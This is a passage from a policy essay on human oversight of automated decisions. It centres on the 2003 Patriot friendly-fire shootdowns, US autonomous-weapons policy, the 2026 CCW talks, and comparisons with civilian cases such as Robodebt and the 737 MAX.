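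Faas and colleagues gave 12 experts in psychology and computer science a similar problem. Each had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI system had given to 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer that the AI marked badly. They also wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, and contact with other overseers.

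These are sensible ideas for designing the job, but the workshops did not test whether they help people catch more errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives reason to doubt that training alone would help. So does the case of Michigan's fraud investigators, whose instructions contained the same mistake as the software. Changes to workload, incentives and the order in which people see information seem more promising.

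Employers could measure the effect directly. Airport security systems project fake images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. A bank or welfare agency could add some deliberately wrong recommendations to its reviewers' queue, count how many they catch, and correct any they miss before anyone is affected. It should also count how many right recommendations they reject, since a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything. Regulators could ask for both figures, and would learn more from them than from a training certificate.

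## Weapons: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the rules under negotiation

The AI Act does not cover weapons, so the rules on who must oversee them come from military policy and the laws of war. Some air-defence systems have been able to choose targets and fire without approval since the 1980s, so armed forces have long experience of supervising them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews using one such system, the Patriot, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen on their own side.

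### How a Patriot battery picks a target

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a control cabin where a small crew watches the screens. It deals with each object in the sky as follows:

1. The radar measures the object's speed, height and direction.
2. The battery sends a radio query called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). A friendly aircraft's transponder should reply with the right code.
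3. Software compares the flight path, and whether there was a reply, with stored criteria. It then classifies the object, for example as an aircraft or a missile.
4. A symbol for that class appears on the crew's screen.
5. In semi-automatic mode, someone in the crew must order the launch. In automatic mode, the battery launches by itself unless someone stops it.

The same crew can therefore be in the loop or on the loop, depending on a setting. Although a correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, the lack of a reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have broken down.

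### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the pilot began his descent, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, apparently coming straight at them. They queried it and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. Their missile killed both men in the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams. The official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry.

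The software misclassified a Tornado descending to land as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria for such missiles were very broad. They covered the many types available around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's transponder had almost certainly failed. The Board thought the most likely cause was a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew did not know that the IFF system could not identify their aircraft. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board considered this a contributory factor, although the codes would have made no difference if the whole transponder had lost power.

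The Patriot crew had little information beyond their own radar picture. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board described the battery as operating "autonomously", by which it meant without direct links, not that it fired automatically. The Board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

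Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado too, because the software would probably have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. An American military investigation later found that the crews had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

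Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, gives a more detailed account in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. Then a ballistic missile seemed to be heading for one of the batteries, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, without an order to fire. Scharre says the missile track was false, possibly because nearby Patriot radars had interfered with each other, and the interceptors hit White's aircraft.

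If this account is right, the new precaution failed because it protected the crew only while the launchers were on standby. The officer wanted to be prepared, but in automatic mode, preparing the launchers to fire caused them to fire.

### Training and trust

After the shootdowns, the Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since its development, to find out what had gone wrong with its crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he identifies two causes. The Army had automated the crews' work without thinking through what people would then be able to do, which left them monitoring a process they only partly understood. It had also trained them in routine drills instead of teaching them to judge when the system might be wrong. Hawley argues that an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the supervision its manual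 prescribes.

His first cause is the one Bainbridge described in industrial plants, but war makes it worse. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the invasion, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would be friendly aircraft. A crew trained to trust the symbol would not know it was wrong so often.

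The Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which did not happen in 2003, and recommended giving operators more control.

Applied to the two incidents, the five questions from the first section give these answers. The F/A-18 column follows Scharre's account.

| Question | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The crew ordered the launch, relying on the software's classification | The software, once the launchers were ready |
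| With what information? | A missile symbol, no IFF reply and no direct link to headquarters | A false missile track |
| In how much time? | About a minute | Almost none after the launchers became ready |
| With what power to refuse? | They could hold fire, but would probably be hit if the symbol was right | They could leave the launchers on standby, but then could not stop a real missile |
| Who answers for harm? | The crew had followed their rules, and the inquiry named eight contributory factors | Hard to say, since nobody ordered the launch |

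The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had real authority to fire or hold fire, but no independent evidence to base the decision on, so their approval was close to token review. Switching every Patriot to semi-automatic mode would have helped White but not the two men in the Tornado.

### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that the Patriot's problems are typical. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems from around the world and studied four that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems.

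Bode and Watts call human control of these systems "meaningless" in two senses. The machines work too fast, on tasks too complex, for an operator to deliberate about a particular shot. And as armed forces hand more tasks to machines, people gradually come to expect less of the operator. Bode and Watts think this has created an unspoken norm, in which governments accept a small human role because they have lived with it for decades. Nobody debated or adopted this norm, yet it could undercut any treaty that requires a larger human role.

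Bode and Watts propose three conditions for real control over a targeting decision. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. She must also understand the situation around her, and be able to question the machine's choice instead of just trusting it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions. Bode and Watts are less hopeful than Hawley, and warn that training is necessary but will not fix everything.

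The case studies are good evidence of how supervision breaks down, but not of how often, because they were selected from systems that had failed. One case also complicates the argument. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew came to believe that the aircraft was descending towards them. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The crew had more control than the crew of a Patriot in automatic mode, but under pressure they acted on a belief that the computer's data contradicted.

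The claim about a norm is harder to test, since Bode and Watts say governments never state the norm openly. But at the treaty talks five years later, at least one government cited air defence much as the two researchers had feared.

### The military reply

In September 2026, diplomats in Geneva considered a phrase requiring people to be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. According to the session's automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), Singapore's delegate objected, giving the example of air defence, where threats can arrive within seconds and a person could not usefully intervene. The delegate added that constant human control contradicts the idea of an autonomous system.

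Missile speeds support Singapore's position. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds, and one three times as fast takes just over two. If ten arrive together, a crew that needs five seconds to approve each shot will be too late for most of them. Failing to fire can also kill people. In 1991 a software timing error kept a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia from tracking an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers.

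But the argument justifies automatic fire only when time is that short. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and using more of it would probably have prevented the deaths. Time pressure also affects only the final decision to fire. People can decide beforehand when to switch to automatic mode, which sector of the sky it covers and how closely a target must match the known threat. The criteria that led the system to misclassify the Tornado were set before the battery switched on its radar, so a lack of time can't explain them.

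Defending a ship against missiles is also an easy case morally, because almost everything that approaches that fast is a weapon. The argument that humans are too slow to decide is much weaker for a drone that searches a town for vehicles to attack, because waiting another minute may not endanger anyone on its own side.

### The American directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The appropriate level may vary with the weapon, the target and the setting. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

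In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American officials explained why they preferred "judgment" to "control". They argued that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment if she pressed a button by reflex whenever the machine recommended a strike. Conversely, a commander might judge carefully where and when to launch a weapon that nobody steers after launch.

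The first half of this argument is right, and Cigna's doctors are a good civilian example. The second half is weaker. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to attack armoured vehicles in an empty valley, and half an hour later a column of refugees enters it. Her judgement was sound when she made it, but it does not protect the refugees if she cannot call the weapon off. A good rule would need both words, because they apply at different moments.

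The directive partly does this. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions from the operator. These rules set operating limits and a safe fallback. The weapon's controls must also be easy for trained operators to understand.

Senior US officials must approve autonomous weapons, except those in certain exempt categories, before formal development and again before use in the field. The reviewers include the Pentagon's head of policy and the second-highest officer in the armed forces. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgement and that tests in realistic conditions show the weapon works. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

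One exemption from senior review covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. A Patriot protecting a base would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because these weapons must respond quickly, and they still need testing and a legal review. But it also means that senior officials need not review the type of weapon whose supervision failed in 2003.

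### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Governments have been discussing rules on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts adopted a report setting out elements of a possible agreement.

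The report first characterises these weapons. Shortly before its adoption the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the test is what a system can do, rather than what its designers intended it to do. According to the United Nations transcript, he also said that a weapon may fall outside the definition if soldiers have picked out the particular enemy formation it attacks, but falls inside if they specify only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon finds its own targets. On a plain reading of the capability test, a Patriot that can fire automatically would count even while its crew approves each launch.

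The experts agreed that "control and human judgment" are necessary for complying with the law. People may exercise this control directly or indirectly. An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Several governments cared a great deal about the change in word order.

Israel said that the old phrase, read as one concept, suggested that a person must control the weapon continuously while it operates, whereas people can also exercise judgement through the design, the mission plan and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain also preferred the new word order, because it considers human mechanisms only one part of the controls a weapon needs. Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted the text to attach "human" to both judgement and control. Under the final wording, the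 machine's own settings can provide some of the control, but people must still make the judgements that the law requires.

This is a smaller defeat for supporters of human control than it may seem, because even the ICRC does not think the law always requires direct control over the weapon. It told the meeting that people must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. A soldier could do this by confining a weapon to one type of target in a small area for ten minutes, after checking no civilians are there.

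The practical measures were more disputed. The draft listed ways to exercise control, such as limits on targets and on the area and duration of an operation. The ICRC considered the list a minimum that applied to every autonomous weapon, and pointed out that it set no figures for area or duration. Canada said the measures were not cumulative obligations, and Bangladesh worried that phrases like "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

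The experts reached consensus partly by cutting references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. France said afterwards that the text also lacked limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Such limits matter because an operator cannot rely on a restriction on area or time that the weapon can change.

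The chair said the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances. This requirement overlaps with predictability but is looser than those in the July draft, which called for adequately predictable and reliable targeting and for tests in varied, realistic conditions. Such tests might have shown that a Tornado coming in to land could look like a missile.

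### What the Review Conference decided

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Human Rights Watch and other campaigners wanted those negotiations to take only a year.

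The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November with a weaker agreement. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and diplomats spent much of the last night arguing over a few words, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Some delegations would not accept one of them, "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

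The experts will work through 2027 and 2028, then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. It could become a binding protocol to the CCW or remain a political declaration. The mandate still goes further than the previous one, which covered only elements of an instrument.

### The positions behind the compromise

Russia maintains that existing law applies in full to autonomous weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason for new restrictions. It accepts that humans must keep control but says each state should choose how. Agreeing that humans must keep control achieves little, however, if each state can define control for itself. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does, which is possible if they are more accurate than the weapons they replace.

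The United States also opposes binding rules, but was more cooperative in September. It praised the passages on control and human judgement, and asked for longer talks, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe how they apply the law. Sharing real practice would be useful since, according to Bode and Watts, governments have never examined theirs openly. Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control.

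These governments' strongest argument is that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Supporters of a treaty answer that this law binds states and people, not machines, and may leave nobody accountable when a machine chooses the target, as ThePrint reports. The law also has few rules on the design choices that determine whether a person can fulfil these duties. The Patriot crew obeyed their rules of engagement and still killed two allies because of flawed classification criteria, flawed training and missing communications.

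The ICRC wants binding rules that would go beyond existing law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would reliably spare the wounded and those trying to surrender. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. These objects remain military, whereas a bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning and be full of civilians by the afternoon.

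These limits would deal with the most dangerous uses, but they would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew thought they were firing at a missile, which is military by nature. A restriction on targets protects people only if the machine can identify the targets correctly, so the ICRC also wants to keep the reliability and testing requirements that the experts removed.

Austria and others seeking a treaty say that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate will settle nothing. About 100 countries backed binding rules at the conference, and 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews. Under the CCW's consensus rule, however, a single state can block an agreement, however large the majority in favor.

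Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider talks outside the CCW, perhaps through the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Supporters of the 1997 landmine treaty took a similar route after consensus talks had produced only weaker limits. The treaty banned the mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

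## What the cases share, and which lessons hold for weapons

Governments have given themselves until the end of 2028 to develop rules for autonomous weapons. Civilian industries have supervised dangerous machines for decades, so it makes sense to look to their experience for guidance. The table answers the five questions from the first section for the main civilian cases and the two Patriot shootdowns.

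| Case | Who decided? | With what information? | In how much time? | With what power to refuse? | Who answered for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car in Tempe | Software, unless the operator stepped in | The road, which she was not watching | Two to four seconds | Wheel and brake | The operator |
| Waymo's taxis | Software, sometimes with advice | Live video, but only after the car asks | Seconds | An assistant advises, and the car can reject the advice | The company |
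| Überlingen | The two crews | For one crew, contradictory instructions | About 35 seconds | Full control of the aircraft | Four managers at the controller's employer |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Software | Several alarms, none naming MCAS | Seconds (Boeing assumed four) | Two cut-off switches | Mainly Boeing |
| Three Mile Island | Automatic systems, then operators | A light that wrongly implied a closed valve | Minutes at first, then hours | They could switch off the emergency cooling | Operators took much of the blame |
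| Factory robots | Engineers, who set the stops beforehand | Signals from gates, scanners and mats | Often under a second | Any worker can stop the arm | Usually the employer or manufacturer |
| Knight Capital | Trading software | 97 emails that nobody acted on | 45 minutes | Staff could disconnect the router but had no guidance | The firm |
| Mammograms in the MASAI trial | One radiologist, or two if the score was high | The image and the software's score | No fixed limit | Freedom to disagree | Usually the health service |
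| Utah's prescription renewals | A physician, in the first phase | Pharmacy records and answers to the software's questions | No fixed limit | Freedom to refuse | The software company |
| Cigna's refusals | A doctor, in name | No patient file | 1.2 seconds on average | Formal authority only | Patients have sued the insurer |
| Robodebt | Software | Yearly income, averaged | Weeks, but no official had to look | The recipient could try to disprove the debt | The government, years later |
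| Michigan's MiDAS | Mostly software | Quarterly wages, averaged | 10 to 14 days for the accused to reply | The accused could appeal | The state, years later |
| Bail in Dane County | A court commissioner | Police and lawyers' accounts, sometimes a score | One hearing | Freedom to ignore the score | Rarely anyone, as judges are immune from most lawsuits |
| SCHUFA's credit scores | The lender in name, the score in practice | A score without its factors | Unknown | Lenders could ignore a low score but almost never did | Partly SCHUFA, since a 2023 ruling |
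| Patriot and Tornado | The crew, relying on software | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | About a minute | They could hold fire, at some risk | No individual |
| Patriot and F/A-18 | Software | A false missile identification | Almost none | They could keep the launchers on standby | Hard to say |

### Where a person made a difference

People clearly improved the outcome in only a few of these cases. The day before the first MAX crash, another Lion Air crew overcame the same fault with an off-duty pilot's help. At Three Mile Island, a supervisor who had recently arrived suggested closing the valve that finally stopped the leak. In Dane County, the commissioner's decisions led to less unnecessary cash bail than following the score would have. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong.

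All of these people had time to think, and most had information from a source other than the machine they were checking. Neither the off-duty pilot nor the supervisor had been working the controls when the trouble began, which may have helped them see what others missed.

Other people reviewed decisions in name only. Cigna's doctors signed refusals without opening a file, and Uber could not show a court that its reviewers in Kraków had influenced most of the dismissals. Michigan's investigators did more, but their instructions contained the same mistake as the software. In each case, the employer had taken away the time or evidence the reviewers needed.

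An attentive person with the power to intervene can also make things worse. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back cooling that the reactor needed, and Knight's technicians removed the code that was working. More authority would not have helped them, because they had misunderstood the problem. But the table probably understates how often people help, because a supervisor braking in time does not lead to an inquiry.

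### Supervision needs time, information and a means to act

This lesson applies to weapons with little change, because soldiers are no better than drivers at watching reliable machines. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked information, and the crew that shot down the F/A-18 lacked time. The ICRC suggests designing autonomous weapons so that they always alert the operator before attacking and leave her enough time to intervene. A weapon that stops missiles seconds from impact could not meet that standard, so a rule based on it would need an exception for such defences.

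Having plenty of time does not help if the information does not reach the person deciding. A report by CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, describes an attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010. The crew of a Predator drone watched two cars, later joined by a pickup truck, for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the video elsewhere told the drone crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground never learned this. The troops believed the people in the vehicles were about to attack and called in helicopters, which caused 23 civilian casualties. The analysts could reach the troops only through the drone crew, who had made the vehicles sound more threatening than the analysts did.

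Software that finds targets could give people more time to think, but armies may choose to fire sooner instead. The US Army's ATLAS project aims to let ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times as fast as crews can by hand. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that such systems leave an operator less room for moral judgement, even if she fires the weapon herself. The software gives her a short list of objects and little time to consider anything else. Schwarz reasons from how these systems work rather than from tests of operators, but her concern is plausible because radiologists often followed wrong suggestions even with the image in front of them.

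### Operating limits, and an enemy who can change the conditions

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining human supervision with limits on the weapon and its surroundings. An army can restrict what a weapon attacks, for how long and over what area. It can also confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while the weapon operates.

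Armed forces already rely heavily on such limits. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey that found 49 existing weapon systems fitting its definition of autonomous. Most such weapons protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming missiles and similar threats. They usually stay within a small area and operate autonomously only for short periods.

Even a simple time limit can greatly reduce the area a weapon could strike. A weapon that can fly in any direction at 60 km/h could strike anywhere within 30 kilometres in half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If it has to stop after five minutes, the area falls to about 80 square kilometres. The commander then has far less ground to check for civilians, and less can change after she has checked it.

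Civilian operating limits work partly because nobody is trying to defeat them, whereas an enemy will try to fool a weapon. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. CNA notes that during the 2003 invasion, Iraqi forces misused symbols such as the Red Crescent, used human shields and put military equipment in protected sites.

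The lesson therefore holds best for limits that a weapon's own side can enforce, such as a five-minute timer, which an enemy cannot easily extend. It holds less well for a requirement that the area be free of civilians, because an enemy can move into a village or bring civilians into an empty area.

CNA recommends starting with easier settings, such as under water or in air defence, and learning from them before trying harder ones. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) similarly considers human involvement by type of mission, such as protecting a position or denying ground to an enemy. Distinguishing between settings and missions is better than applying one rule to every weapon, but success in an easy setting is weak evidence about a hard one, since a weapon that reliably recognises warships at sea may be unable to tell fighters from civilians.

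### Holding fire as a fallback

A weapon needs a safe fallback as much as a driverless taxi does, and this usually means holding fire. If a weapon that searches for tanks holds fire because a target is uncertain, the army may miss a tank, but bystanders are safer. If a missile-defence system holds fire, the people it protects may die. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback for each task.

Losing contact with the operator is a harder problem. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, explains in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the Global Hawk, an unarmed American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses its link. An armed drone could do the same, but an enemy could then easily stop it by jamming the link. If the drone continued its mission instead, nobody could call it off.

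A commander could let a jammed weapon continue for a few minutes against one type of target in an area she has just checked, then require it to abandon the attack. This would still put some bystanders at risk, but she would have decided to accept that risk before launch. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control. This requirement alone would not settle what a jammed weapon should do, because remote manual control needs a working link.

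Cummings also imagines a weapon that detects a child in the last seconds of an attack and diverts to a less harmful spot. She says this is impossible for the same missile under human control today. Diverting could save lives, but only if the software could recognise the child, and she considers current computer vision too unreliable for that kind of task.

### When a safety record can replace a supervisor

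Waymo defends its driverless taxis mainly with their crash record. In Technology and Society, Cummings proposes a similar standard for weapons, which she calls "meaningful human certification". Senior people would certify which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed forces would then have to prove that the weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. If a weapon ever met that standard, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it.

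Her argument starts from how badly people can choose targets under pressure. In 1994 two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a colleague speaking to the fighter pilots from the same plane did not know this.

Cummings cites the Tomahawk cruise missile as a machine that already does better than a pilot, at least against buildings and bridges. But people choose a Tomahawk's target in advance, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Its accuracy is evidence that a machine can reach a known place, but doesn't show that a machine can recognise an enemy.

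Accuracy also cannot correct a wrong choice of target. In 1999 an American guided bomb struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because intelligence staff had supplied the wrong coordinates. Cummings's proposal therefore requires certification of the target as well as the weapon.

The larger difficulty is that war rarely supplies enough data. To be 95% confident that a weapon makes a mistake in fewer than one attack in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without a single mistake, in conditions like those it will face. Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion. Exercises and simulations can provide more trials, but an enemy may do something the testers never tried. Armies may also be unable to count the victims in territory they do not hold. For outsiders, public information does not always show how far people took part in a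 particular attack, as A News notes.

CNA describes a study from Afghanistan in which drones had civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite the drones' good cameras and precise weapons. The researchers traced this partly to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. The finding applies only to that period and setting, but it suggests that testers should assess the whole operation, including the people and communications around the weapon.

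Cummings admits that engineers do not yet know how to certify systems that rely on machine learning. She describes a vision program that misidentified a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine when they appeared in unusual positions, such as lying on one side. Objects in such positions are common on a battlefield. More recently, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) called for banning generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, from controlling any weapon until researchers can predict when it will make things up.

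For now, Cummings and the ICRC would both keep weapons that rely on machine learning away from most moving targets. They disagree about what should happen if such a weapon ever proves more accurate than a person. Certification would also depend on capable testers, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang.

### No appeal after an attack

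The refunds after Robodebt and MiDAS came late, but they undid part of the harm. Nobody can reverse a death, so appeals would not work for weapons. The checks that an appeal would provide have to happen before the attack.

California lets health insurers use software to approve treatment but not to refuse it. A similar rule for weapons would let software cancel an attack but require a person to start one. This would suit a drone that searches for vehicles. It would work less well for missile defence, where people can also die if the system waits for a person or wrongly cancels a shot.

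Regulators can take a civilian machine out of service after it kills people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. The Patriots stayed in the field after one shot down the Tornado, because Iraqi missiles were still a threat, and ten days later they killed Nathan White. Since an army may be unable to ground a weapon during a war, it needs to learn as much as possible from mistakes that kill nobody. The Senate committee's draft would help by creating a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

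### Duties beyond the last person in the chain

After the Tempe crash, only the operator was held criminally responsible, although her employer had removed important safeguards. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted managers instead. Armed forces also choose designs, write procedures and train crews, so both they and the person who fires should have duties.

CNA's account of the F/A-18 shootdown shows that many decisions before the final one to fire mattered. An early-warning aircraft was tracking the two Navy jets as friendly, but the Patriot's operators did not connect that information with their own radar track. Planners had not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base. Training had not emphasised comparing sources, and the battery did not consult a higher command that might have had a clearer picture. CNA therefore argues that people should exercise control throughout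 the targeting process, because a rule covering only the final decision would miss most of these opportunities to prevent a mistake.

Attacks without autonomous weapons also support CNA's argument. About half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan came from incidents in which they mistook civilians for combatants. In Kunar Province in 2011, soldiers saw four figures on a ridge and thought they were armed men preparing to attack. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the soldiers' attack killed one of them and wounded four people in all.

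From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan did more at the planning stage to avoid harming civilians. They studied what normal daily life looked like in an area, and positioned snipers in advance so that they would need fewer bombs and artillery shells. They caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to their missions. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear from the figures how much any one measure helped, and the Kunar attack happened two years into the reforms. The figures are still reasonable evidence that better preparation prevents some mistakes that a person at the trigger would miss.

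Spreading control widely is also risky, because planners, engineers and operators may each assume that someone else has checked. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that no weapon is truly autonomous, because every decision to use force is made within wider processes and policies. That is true, but it does not identify who must answer for a particular attack. The tracing condition would require at least one person who understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. The organisation's duties should add to that person's duties rather than replace them.

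Manufacturers need duties too. Cummings says American law protects arms makers from liability for battlefield accidents, and she wants to end that protection. A jury could make Tesla pay part of the damages for a crash that a careless driver caused, which gives carmakers a reason to fix dangerous designs.

### Should weapons meet stricter standards than cars?

The ICRC concludes from civilian robots, aircraft and cars that standards for human control of weapons should be "at least as stringent" as civilian ones. It treats supervision and the ability to switch a weapon off as an absolute minimum, and doubts that autonomous weapons can be lawful except in very narrow and simple settings. After the conference in November, it again urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

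It would be odd to hold weapons to a lower safety standard than welding robots, but not all civilian standards require constant supervision. When the ICRC published its review in 2019, rules for testing self-driving cars generally required a driver who could take over, but Waymo now carries passengers without one. A government could argue that a weapon with a good enough safety case needs no supervisor either. The ICRC's comparison is therefore a stronger argument for operating limits and proof of safety than for constant supervision, since regulators still require the first two of driverless cars.

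Civilian standards also offer no model for choosing whom to injure, and better engineering will not remove this limit to the comparison. A factory robot has failed if it injures anyone, so its standard can treat all contact above a certain force as dangerous. A weapon is supposed to injure some people and spare others, so its standard has to cover that choice.

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, show that by 2018 the American defence department's policy required human judgement over the use of force, while the transport department's guidance no longer assumed that a vehicle needed a human driver. The paper distinguishes direct control, which concerns how far a system depends on a person, from indirect control, which concerns how far people can trust its performance. Direct control includes, for example, a driver's ability to override a car,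 and indirect control includes thorough testing before the car is sold.

The two policies contradict each other less than they seem to. Driverless cars can build up a safety record over millions of ordinary trips, so there is more reason to rely on their performance. The Pentagon's directive also combines the two types of control by requiring both realistic tests and weapons that stop or consult their operators when necessary. However, Firlej and Taeihagh studied official documents, so their work shows how officials understood control rather than whether it worked.

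CNA would focus less on control itself and more on the number of mistaken attacks. It cites an early study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars. The self-driving cars followed the rules and were never at fault, but they did not anticipate other people's bad driving. CNA infers that a weapon could obey the law of war and still kill people whom extra precautions would have saved. The crash figure is out of date, and in Waymo's much larger record self-driving cars now crash less often than ordinary cars, but the point about precautions does not depend on that figure.

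Measuring results is a good way to find out whether control works, but it cannot replace control where there are too few results to measure. Until there are enough, governments have good reason to require both evidence of performance before they deploy a weapon and direct human control while it operates, except where an attack leaves no time for such control.

American policy may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene and records of how a weapon selected its targets. A House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon. Neither had become law when Liang wrote.

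### Would a better safety record settle the matter?

Some people object that killing by machine is wrong however accurate the machine is. On this view, nobody should die in an attack unless a person has considered whether to take a life and accepts the moral weight of doing so. They argue that software matching a body to a target profile cannot understand that the target is a person with a life to lose, so killing this way denies the victim's dignity even if the law permits the attack. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, raised this concern in 2013.

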